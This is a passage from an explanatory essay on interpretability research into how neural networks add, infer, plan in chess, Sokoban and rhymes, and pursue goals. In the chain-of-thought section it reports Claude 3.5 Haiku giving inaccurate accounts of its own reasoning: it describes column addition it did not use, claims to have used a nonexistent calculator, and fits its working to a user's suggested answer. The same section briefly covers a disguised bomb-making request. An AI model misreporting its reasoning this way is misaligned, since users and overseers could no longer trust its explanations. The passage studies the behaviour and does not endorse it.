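Two positions suit Newton's method because they show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving. If **a** is its acceleration and Δ*t* is a short time step, then

**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_previous + **a**Δ*t*².

The missing quantity is the acceleration, which comes from the force. All of Liu and colleagues' orbits had the same central mass, so the current position was enough to determine the acceleration. Vafa and colleagues' stars had different masses, so a context of two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly each star pulls, and therefore not enough to solve the original problem.

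The network with the longer context made better long-range predictions, probably because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out their errors. But it represented the gravitational force less precisely, even though Liu and colleagues had generated the orbits by calculating the effect of gravity step by step. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one less like the process that produced the data.

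What counts as the generating process again depends on the level of description. Gravity moves real planets, but Vafa and colleagues obtained their simulated orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. A network that fitted ellipses to the simulated orbits would be closer to the program that generated them than a network that calculated forces.

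Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, which do not show that the networks use what the probes read. The equation above also gives another reason for caution. It can be rearranged to give the acceleration as

**a** ≈ (**r**_next − 2**r**_now + **r**_previous) / Δ*t*².

A linear probe could therefore approximately recover the force from two past positions and an accurate prediction, even if the network made the prediction in some other way. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because the network with the longer context received the same recent positions and also predicted accurately.

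Interventions would provide better evidence. If the long-context network uses the ellipse, swapping in the size of another orbit's ellipse should move its later predictions onto a larger or smaller orbit. If the short-context network uses the force, swapping in a different force should shift the next predicted position by the amount the equation gives. Giving a planet a sudden push would be the equivalent of a detour. The short-context network should recover once both of its input positions come from after the push, while the long-context network would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from the old orbit.

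## Reasoning: arithmetic, multi-step inference and written explanations

Addition is a good starting point for studying reasoning because people know several ways to add and can work out what each would look like inside a network. Researchers have traced in some detail how several networks add. None of them adds in columns, although one describes the column method when asked how it got its answer.

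### From memorising to computing

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A small transformer trained on some of these sums first memorises their answers and gets most other sums wrong. Much later in training, it quite suddenly starts to answer new sums correctly, a change researchers call grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, someone discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

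Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out that the network had learned to add by rotating points around circles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) outlines the method. For numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, the network uses a few frequencies of the form ω = 2π*k*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number, and takes these steps:

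1. Represent *a* by cos(ω*a*) and sin(ω*a*), which give a point on a circle, and represent *b* in the same way.
2. Combine the two using identities such as cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*)cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*)sin(ω*b*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), add up the scores for all the frequencies, and choose the answer with the highest total.

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, the same angle as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but the answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87, so a small error could lead to the wrong answer. Adding the scores for *k* = 5 gives the right answer a total of 2 and no wrong answer more than 1. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*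 (2025).

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the network's parameters and activations and by ablating frequencies. They also found that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The network memorises the answers to the training sums, gradually builds the rotation method alongside them, and then removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the parts responsible for grokking form before the sharp improvement on new sums.

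Beckmann and Queloz argue that this shift is hard to explain if networks only match surface statistics, especially since the network usually becomes simpler in the process. Their argument is convincing for these small networks, but the procedure that replaces the lookup table is still not the one that generated the data. An ordinary program for such sums adds the two numbers and takes the remainder, while the network uses circles and cosines to get the same answers.

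Other networks learn other procedures for the same sums, depending on their design and training settings. Researchers can also miss a procedure if they look for the wrong variables. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks doing modular multiplication turn it into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave remainders of 2 and 4 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. When the analysis uses these exponents, only a few frequencies remain. When it used the numbers themselves, the networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. Probes for black and white discs in Othello had failed for a similar reason.

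### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between prompts to find the parts of each model that affect the answer. In Llama3-8B's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

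Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. Neurons for several different patterns respond to 226 − 68, and each adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

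When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Ablating neurons for several patterns that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

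The heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually, with no sign of grokking, and accounted for most of the model's accuracy at every stage examined. But the analysis started at training step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model was already good at arithmetic, so it could have missed an earlier period of memorising.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about Llama3.1-8B. They found that the activations for a number *a* roughly fit the formula

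*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and the others place it on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

For 47 + 38, the circle that repeats every 10 numbers has 47 at 252° and 38 at 288°. These add up to 540°, the same angle as 180°, which stands for a final digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 169.2° and 136.8°, and their sum, 306°, stands for 85. If the angles were exact, this second circle would be enough to give the answer, but 85 and 86 are only 3.6° apart on it. They are 36° apart on the first circle, so noise in the angles is less likely to change the final digit there.

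To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a problem, ran the model on the changed problem, and replaced the new number's activations. They then measured how much the score of the original problem's answer rose.

| Replacement activations | Largest rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The actual activations for the original number | 8.34 |
| The helix (nine terms) | 7.21 |
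| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial (nine terms) | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix to add. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

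In GPT-J, attention brings the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the trigonometric calculation that should produce the sum's helix. They found that this helix had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, and suggested that models may combine rotation with other methods.

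The two accounts disagree less than their conclusions imply. A neuron that reads the circle for final digits will respond to sums ending in 5, which Nikankin and colleagues could count as a heuristic. The accounts differ over whether the model uses trigonometry or a large collection of separate rules to get from the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

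All these models read a number such as 47 as a single token, so they would have to extract its digits before they could add column by column. Models that read each digit separately must combine the digits, and may add differently.

### Claude's sum and its explanation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement network that approximates the model's activations with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affect one another. They then tested their findings by changing the features in the original model.

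For 36 + 59, the model works out the approximate size of the answer and its final digit in parallel:

- **Size.** Features for adding something near 57 activate others for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. These activate features for a sum near 92.
- **Final digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 activate others for adding a 6 and a 9 as final digits. These activate features for a sum ending in 5.

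Combining the estimate of 92 with the final digit 5 gives 95. The model does not need to carry, because the estimate determines the tens digit of the answer. The tens digits being added, 3 and 5, allow either 85 or 95, and 95 is closer to 92. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to column addition. The explanation is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, as many people do, but there is no sign that it carries the 1.

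Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its data, but it learned to add through whatever parameter changes reduced its errors. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method, so the model describes the column method as people do without using it. We can't take such a description as evidence of what the model does unless the activations support it.

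The model's method is much more general than a list of memorised sums. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 is from 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead.

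These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Two-step inference

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could use a direct association between Dallas and Austin that it learned from similar sentences.

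Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also suppressed the features for Texas in the Dallas question and activated the features for California, taken from the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin, it would still have answered "Austin".

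One weakness of the swap is that the features taken from the Oakland question might have carried its answer, "Sacramento", along with the state. In the stories about Bob and Carla, the swap produced "beer", which was not the answer to either story. An equivalent test here would take the California features from a question with a different answer, such as one about the state's largest city. The model should still answer "Sacramento", which it could not have copied from that question. However, Lindsey and colleagues identified separate features for saying "Sacramento" and swapped only those for California, which makes copying less likely.

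They also found direct links from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to use both two-step inference and this shortcut, so there is no single answer to which one it "really" uses. Beckmann and Queloz describe this mixture of structured mechanisms and heuristics as typical of language models.

In a medical example, the intermediate step was a diagnosis that the prompt did not name. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances, and its features for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, were active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, another diagnosis the model had represented.

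### Keeping track of a changing state

Some problems need many more steps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track three or five objects through sequences of up to 100 rearrangements and predict the order after each one. For example, if three cups start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

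The obvious method is to apply the moves one at a time. A transformer that applied one move per layer would need 100 layers for the longest sequences. The associative algorithm instead combines the moves in pairs, since any two successive rearrangements amount to a single one, and then combines the results in pairs again. Each round doubles the number of moves that each result covers, so seven rounds are enough for 100 moves.

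A variant, the parity-associative algorithm, first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, a property called parity. An even number of swaps from ABC can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity rules out half of the six possible orders. The algorithm then combines moves in pairs to narrow down the remaining three.

Li and colleagues predicted the results of probes and swaps for each algorithm, and every type of model they analysed closely matched one of these two. They found no evidence that models applied the moves one by one.

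| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Reading parity with a linear probe | Only in the last layer, or not at all | In earlier layers |
| Order of learning | Parity and arrangement together | Parity first |
| Sequences longer than in training | Both start to fail at the same length | Parity stays accurate for longer than the arrangement |

Both kinds of model predicted the order very accurately for sequences as long as those in training, but their accuracy fell rapidly on longer ones. Models with the associative algorithm usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others did.

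Which algorithm a model learned depended on its architecture, its starting parameters and even the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models that had already trained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those that started from random parameters tended to learn the parity-associative one. First training a Pythia model to predict parity switched it to the parity-associative algorithm.

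Li and colleagues emphasise that a model must show these patterns if it uses the algorithm, but that a model could show them without using it. The tests are therefore better at excluding algorithms than at confirming them. They provide good evidence against step-by-step updating, which is how a programmer would normally generate these sequences.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A language model can still work step by step by writing. If it writes down the order of the cups after each move, it can read that order back before working out the next move. Each token it writes also gives it another pass through its layers. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects the process that produces the answer.

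The text a model writes can change its later computation by bringing together information that the model had not yet combined. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user disguised a request for bomb-making instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for making a bomb became active only after it had started its reply by restating the request. When the researchers activated one of these features earlier, the model could refuse at once.

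In the same study, the model found the square root of 0.64 by first working out the square root of 64, as its text indicated. Another problem required cos(23423), which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation, but they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

In the last case, the user suggested that the final answer to a problem involving cos(23423) was 4. The model was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader who checked the step roughly might well accept 0.8.

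Researchers can also test written reasoning by changing the text:

- **Cutting it short.** They stop the model partway and ask for its answer. If the answer is already the same as after the full text, the remaining steps may have been unnecessary.
- **Editing it.** They insert an error and let the model continue. If the working for 47 + 38 says that 7 + 8 = 16, a model that relies on the text should answer 86.

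If the answer stays the same after such a change, we can't tell whether the model ignored the text or corrected the error. A changed answer can also mislead. If we replaced 0.8 with 0.6 in the cosine problem, the model would probably multiply by 5 and answer 3. Its answer would depend on the written step, even though it had originally chosen 0.8 to reach the user's answer.

Changing the user's suggestion is a better test in this case. Lindsey and colleagues tried several suggested answers, and the model's reasoning about the cosine consistently ended at the suggested one. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, whatever the user suggested.

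Researchers can also use a probe to try to read the final answer from the activations before the written reasoning reaches it. Success would suggest that the answer was fixed early. But if the user has already suggested an answer, a probe could probably read that answer in both the cosine and the square-root problems, although the suggestion determined the reasoning in only one of them. Similarly, the early activations that helped models answer correctly in the 2026 copying experiments might have encoded an approach to the problem rather than the answer.

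These results show that the same model's written reasoning can be faithful in one problem and misleading in another. They don't show how often either happens, because Lindsey and colleagues chose artificial problems in which they already suspected what they would find. Their method also does not trace why attention picks out particular information, so they could not explain why the model used the suggestion about the cosine but ignored the one about the square root.

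### Proofs that nobody had found before

Claude 3.5 Haiku is far less capable than the leading models of 2026, which have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 further results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November. The proof includes 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

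Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have recited them the way Block's conversation machine recites replies that its programmers worked out beforehand. Some of the results even contradict what many experts believed. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that this exponent was 2, but OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4.

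Recitation therefore can't explain everything leading models do, although they may still recite answers to familiar questions. The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether the models reason as people do, because Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, however the model found it. A model could reach a valid proof through insight, an enormous number of failed attempts, or both.

The finished proofs differ in how familiar their methods are. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found that its proof relied on a strange new construction and called it "alien craziness". Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural construction. OpenAI explains that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture starts from a familiar geometric idea and extends it with algebraic number theory. Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians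 substantially improved the result within weeks, so they could evidently follow and use its ideas. Neither proof reveals much about how the model searched, since a finished proof usually leaves out failed attempts, whoever wrote it.

The proofs also do not show what imitation training alone can achieve. Reinforcement learning can reward any proof that a checker accepts, even one unlike anything a person has written.

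## Planning: looking ahead versus copying a planner's choices

You can't tell from a chess move how the player found it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle in which White can win only by moving a knight to g6. A black pawn has to take the knight, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player might find the knight move by picturing the capture and the rook on h4, or might play it without looking ahead, having seen many similar positions in which giving up a knight on g6 wins.

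A network plans if it represents possible future states or actions, compares options by where they would lead, and uses the comparison to choose what to do now. A learned reflex maps the current situation directly to an action. If a network learned its reflexes from a planner's choices, it may act just as the planner would without representing any consequences. Look-ahead falls between planning and reflex, because the network works out one likely future and uses it but does not compare it with others.

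In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) turn part of this definition into a test. They call a plan causally represented if a simple probe can read the network's future actions from its activations, and if editing what the probe reads changes the actions to match. They reserve "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best.

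### Chess without search

The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could reproduce the results without searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They converted each score *s*, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

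win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*s*)).

An advantage of one pawn (*s* = 100) gives about 59%. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals the percentage falls into, given a position and a move. During a game, a simple program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the best prediction. The program looks no further ahead, so anything that Stockfish found by searching deeper has to come from a single pass through the network.

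| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's evaluations | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, network that proposes moves | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero with search | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela with search | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network's rating was 2895, which is grandmaster level, but against other programs it was only 2299. The network cannot have solved most of the puzzles from memory, because only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data.

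It still fell well short of Stockfish. One weakness appeared in positions that were already won. Checkmates in three moves and in five both fall into the highest interval, and the network has no record of its earlier moves. It could therefore start towards one checkmate, switch to another on the next move and never finish. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. The training labels partly explain the network's apparent lack of a plan. They gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so a network that did look ahead internally could also have learned to switch between checkmates.

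Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the network's activations in their main experiments. They compared smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters but different numbers of layers. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, the one with 16 solved 81.3% and the one with 32 solved 79.5%. More layers allow more steps of look-ahead, but also more elaborate pattern recognition.

Performance in unfamiliar positions gives some evidence about how a network chooses its moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to output Stockfish's preferred move. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Stockfish searches in the same way from any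 starting position, so the drop suggests that the network depends more on familiar patterns than Stockfish does. Against opponents on Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because people also rely on memorised patterns and openings.

The network came last in a third game, Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. This result is harder to interpret because Black wins by capturing every pawn, and nothing in the network's input indicates that the aim has changed. Even an excellent planner would do badly as Black if it were still trying to give checkmate. Yet the network won 76 of its 250 games as Black and only 31 as White, whose aim is still checkmate.

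### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because such puzzles are more likely to need look-ahead. They numbered both players' moves in order, so in the opening example the knight move is first, the pawn's capture second and the rook move third. Given the square where the first move lands, a probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained network.

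To test whether the network uses this information, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

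One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single attention value linking these squares to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing it had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 attention values together.

Neither the probe nor the swap rules out that the decoded future move could be a by-product of recognising a pattern. For example, the network might have learned to detect positions in which a knight sacrifice on g6 allows a rook to give checkmate on h4. Its activations would then contain information about h4, and swapping them would disrupt the pattern and make the knight move less likely.

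Another experiment by Jenner and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. Some attention heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece, such as a rook or a knight. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square it would move to. They left intact the connection that represents the third move itself. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this reduced the log odds of the network's top move by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece would do on a square it has not yet reached.

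In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they weakened with distance. The head in layer 12 handled the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, which suggests a general mechanism more than a separate memorised pattern for each depth. But Cruz found no direct effect from the squares of the opponent's replies, although probes could read some information about them. This is odd for a planner, since the third move makes sense only after a particular reply, though Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious. Cruz concludes that we cannot tell from this evidence whether the network truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

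The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by supervised training on the results of tree search with an earlier Leela model. Like the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations, it learned to reproduce what a search procedure had found. However, its training games came from Leela playing itself, in a reinforcement process that improved both the network and the search it guided. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a fixed teacher, and Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela in design and strength. Repeating the same swaps on that network would better test whether copying a planner's evaluations is enough to produce look-ahead.

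### Does Leela weigh one line against another?

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Swapping activations on the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network's choice of first move depended partly on what each move leads to.

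Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. For each of the network's top two moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most affected it. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features. The network seems to assess the moves largely in parallel and to compare them mainly at the end, when it turns their scores into probabilities. That final step would compare alternatives, but a reflex that scores every move separately would have the same step.

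Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. A program that searched even one move ahead would have found the checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8% and gave another move 35.8%. When they ablated a feature that detects one of White's pawns, far from the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%.

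A network can make such mistakes even when its look-ahead works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. They repeated the earlier probes and swaps on 8,648 of these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual. The later layers favoured safer moves, even though most of the solutions required a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

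Sandmann and colleagues also ran the lost puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so a perfect imitator of it would have solved nearly all of them. Leela's network has learned some look-ahead, but combines it with general preferences that can outweigh it, so finding the look-ahead is not enough to predict which move the network will play.

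### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. It was trained without a search program or example solutions, so it is good evidence of what planning can look like inside a network, but not evidence that imitation produces planning.

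Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that they could use probes to read plans from the network and that editing the plans changed its actions. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the network became able to benefit from extra computation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a similar network on harder levels. Their probe predicted the directions of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the network's planned direction for pushing a box, its next action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. Edits that would have left a box stuck tended to fail. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked. A probe for the player's own path was also fairly accurate, but edits to that path worked in only 7.1%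 of cases.

Giving a network extra computation provides evidence that the chess studies lack. Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the opening position six extra times before letting it move. Its success rate rose by 4.7%, and the plan that the probe decoded became longer and more accurate. A network that only reacted to the current position should gain little from seeing it again. The network also gets extra computation by walking the player in a circle early in some levels without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty. Six extra computation steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.

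In 2024 the researchers found no sign that the network held several plans at once or estimated the value of each. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's parameters and found a more detailed mechanism:

1. The network has groups of activations for the four directions. High activation on a square means that a box on that square will move in that direction.
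2. Short pieces of path start at the boxes and at the targets, and the network extends them one square at a time from both ends.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can develop.
4. When pieces of path conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what these path activations had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining activations. The researchers also used the mechanism to make a successful prediction. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when they made the parameters that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

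This evidence comes closer to meeting the full definition of planning than the evidence from Leela does. The network represents future moves, alternatives compete, and the winner determines what the network does. But the alternatives compete on the strengths of partial paths, which is a cruder comparison than predicting how each complete plan would turn out.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Writing a rhyming couplet can also require planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives the example of a first line that ends in "fright" and a second that reads "and hoped that dawn would end the night". A language model could choose "night" first and write a line that leads to it, or it could start writing and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

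Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhymes in advance. Features for possible rhyming words became active at the end of the first line of a poem, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers changed these features, the model wrote a different second line that ended in a different word.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents something about the target word well before reaching it. In backward planning, the target influences the words leading up to it. The distinction matters because the first line already determines the rhyme sound. A model that stores "must rhyme with fright" and uses this only at the last word has stored a constraint, which is much less than planning. If the model writes "dawn" because it will later write "night", the target has affected the choice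 of an earlier word.

The evidence on backward planning conflicts. *What's the plan?* tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering with the difference between average activations for different rhymes changed both forward and backward planning across these models, so even fairly small models seem to prepare their rhymes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a narrower ability in the Qwen-3 models. At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. This steering changed the rhyme in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters). The researchers then removed the last word from each steered second line and had the unsteered models complete it. Lines written towards the new rhyme should have favoured it, but the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.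 The larger models had apparently prepared the rhyme without adapting the rest of the line to it.

The two studies used different models and different kinds of steering, so both results may be right. Multiplying features by 7 may push activations well outside their normal range. *Where's the Plan?* proposes a stricter test that avoids such scaling. A position and layer count as an active planning site only if copying in activations from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme.

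Even successful backward planning would show only that the model settles on a word and writes towards it. To compare alternatives, the model would have to choose between "night" and "light" based on the sort of line each allows. Several candidate words were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at once, but the model could have chosen among them only by how well each fitted the first line. One way to check would be to swap in information that makes a good line ending in "night" harder to write, while leaving "night" just as likely after "fright". A model that compares the lines each word allows should then switch to "light" before it writes the second line.

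## Goals: pursuing an outcome versus playing a character who does

A chess network that copies a strong engine may look ahead as though it were trying to win. But it could also produce the same moves by predicting what the engine would play, without having the goal of winning. Roughly, a system has a goal if it represents an outcome, chooses actions because they lead to that outcome, and finds another way when the usual one no longer works. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contrast in psychology between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on what an action leads to, and habit, which changes little when its result stops mattering.

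### Copying someone who wants coffee

Suppose an office worker walks every morning from a desk to the coffee machine in the north-east corner, and a network trains on records of these walks to predict the worker's next move. At each step, the network receives a plan of the whole floor, showing the machine and the worker, but the worker sees only what is nearby. The network could have learned to follow the route, to reach the corner, to reach the machine, or to predict the worker's moves from what the worker wants and believes.

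On ordinary mornings, all four possibilities give the same predictions and the same training error, so a million more ordinary mornings would not tell them apart. Two changes to the office would:

| What the network learned | Chairs block the usual corridor | Someone moves the machine overnight without telling the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The route | Stops at the chairs | Goes to the corner and stops |
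| To reach the corner | Takes another corridor | Goes to the corner and stops |
| To reach the machine | Takes another corridor | Goes straight to the machine |
| To predict the worker | Takes another corridor | Goes to the corner, then searches |

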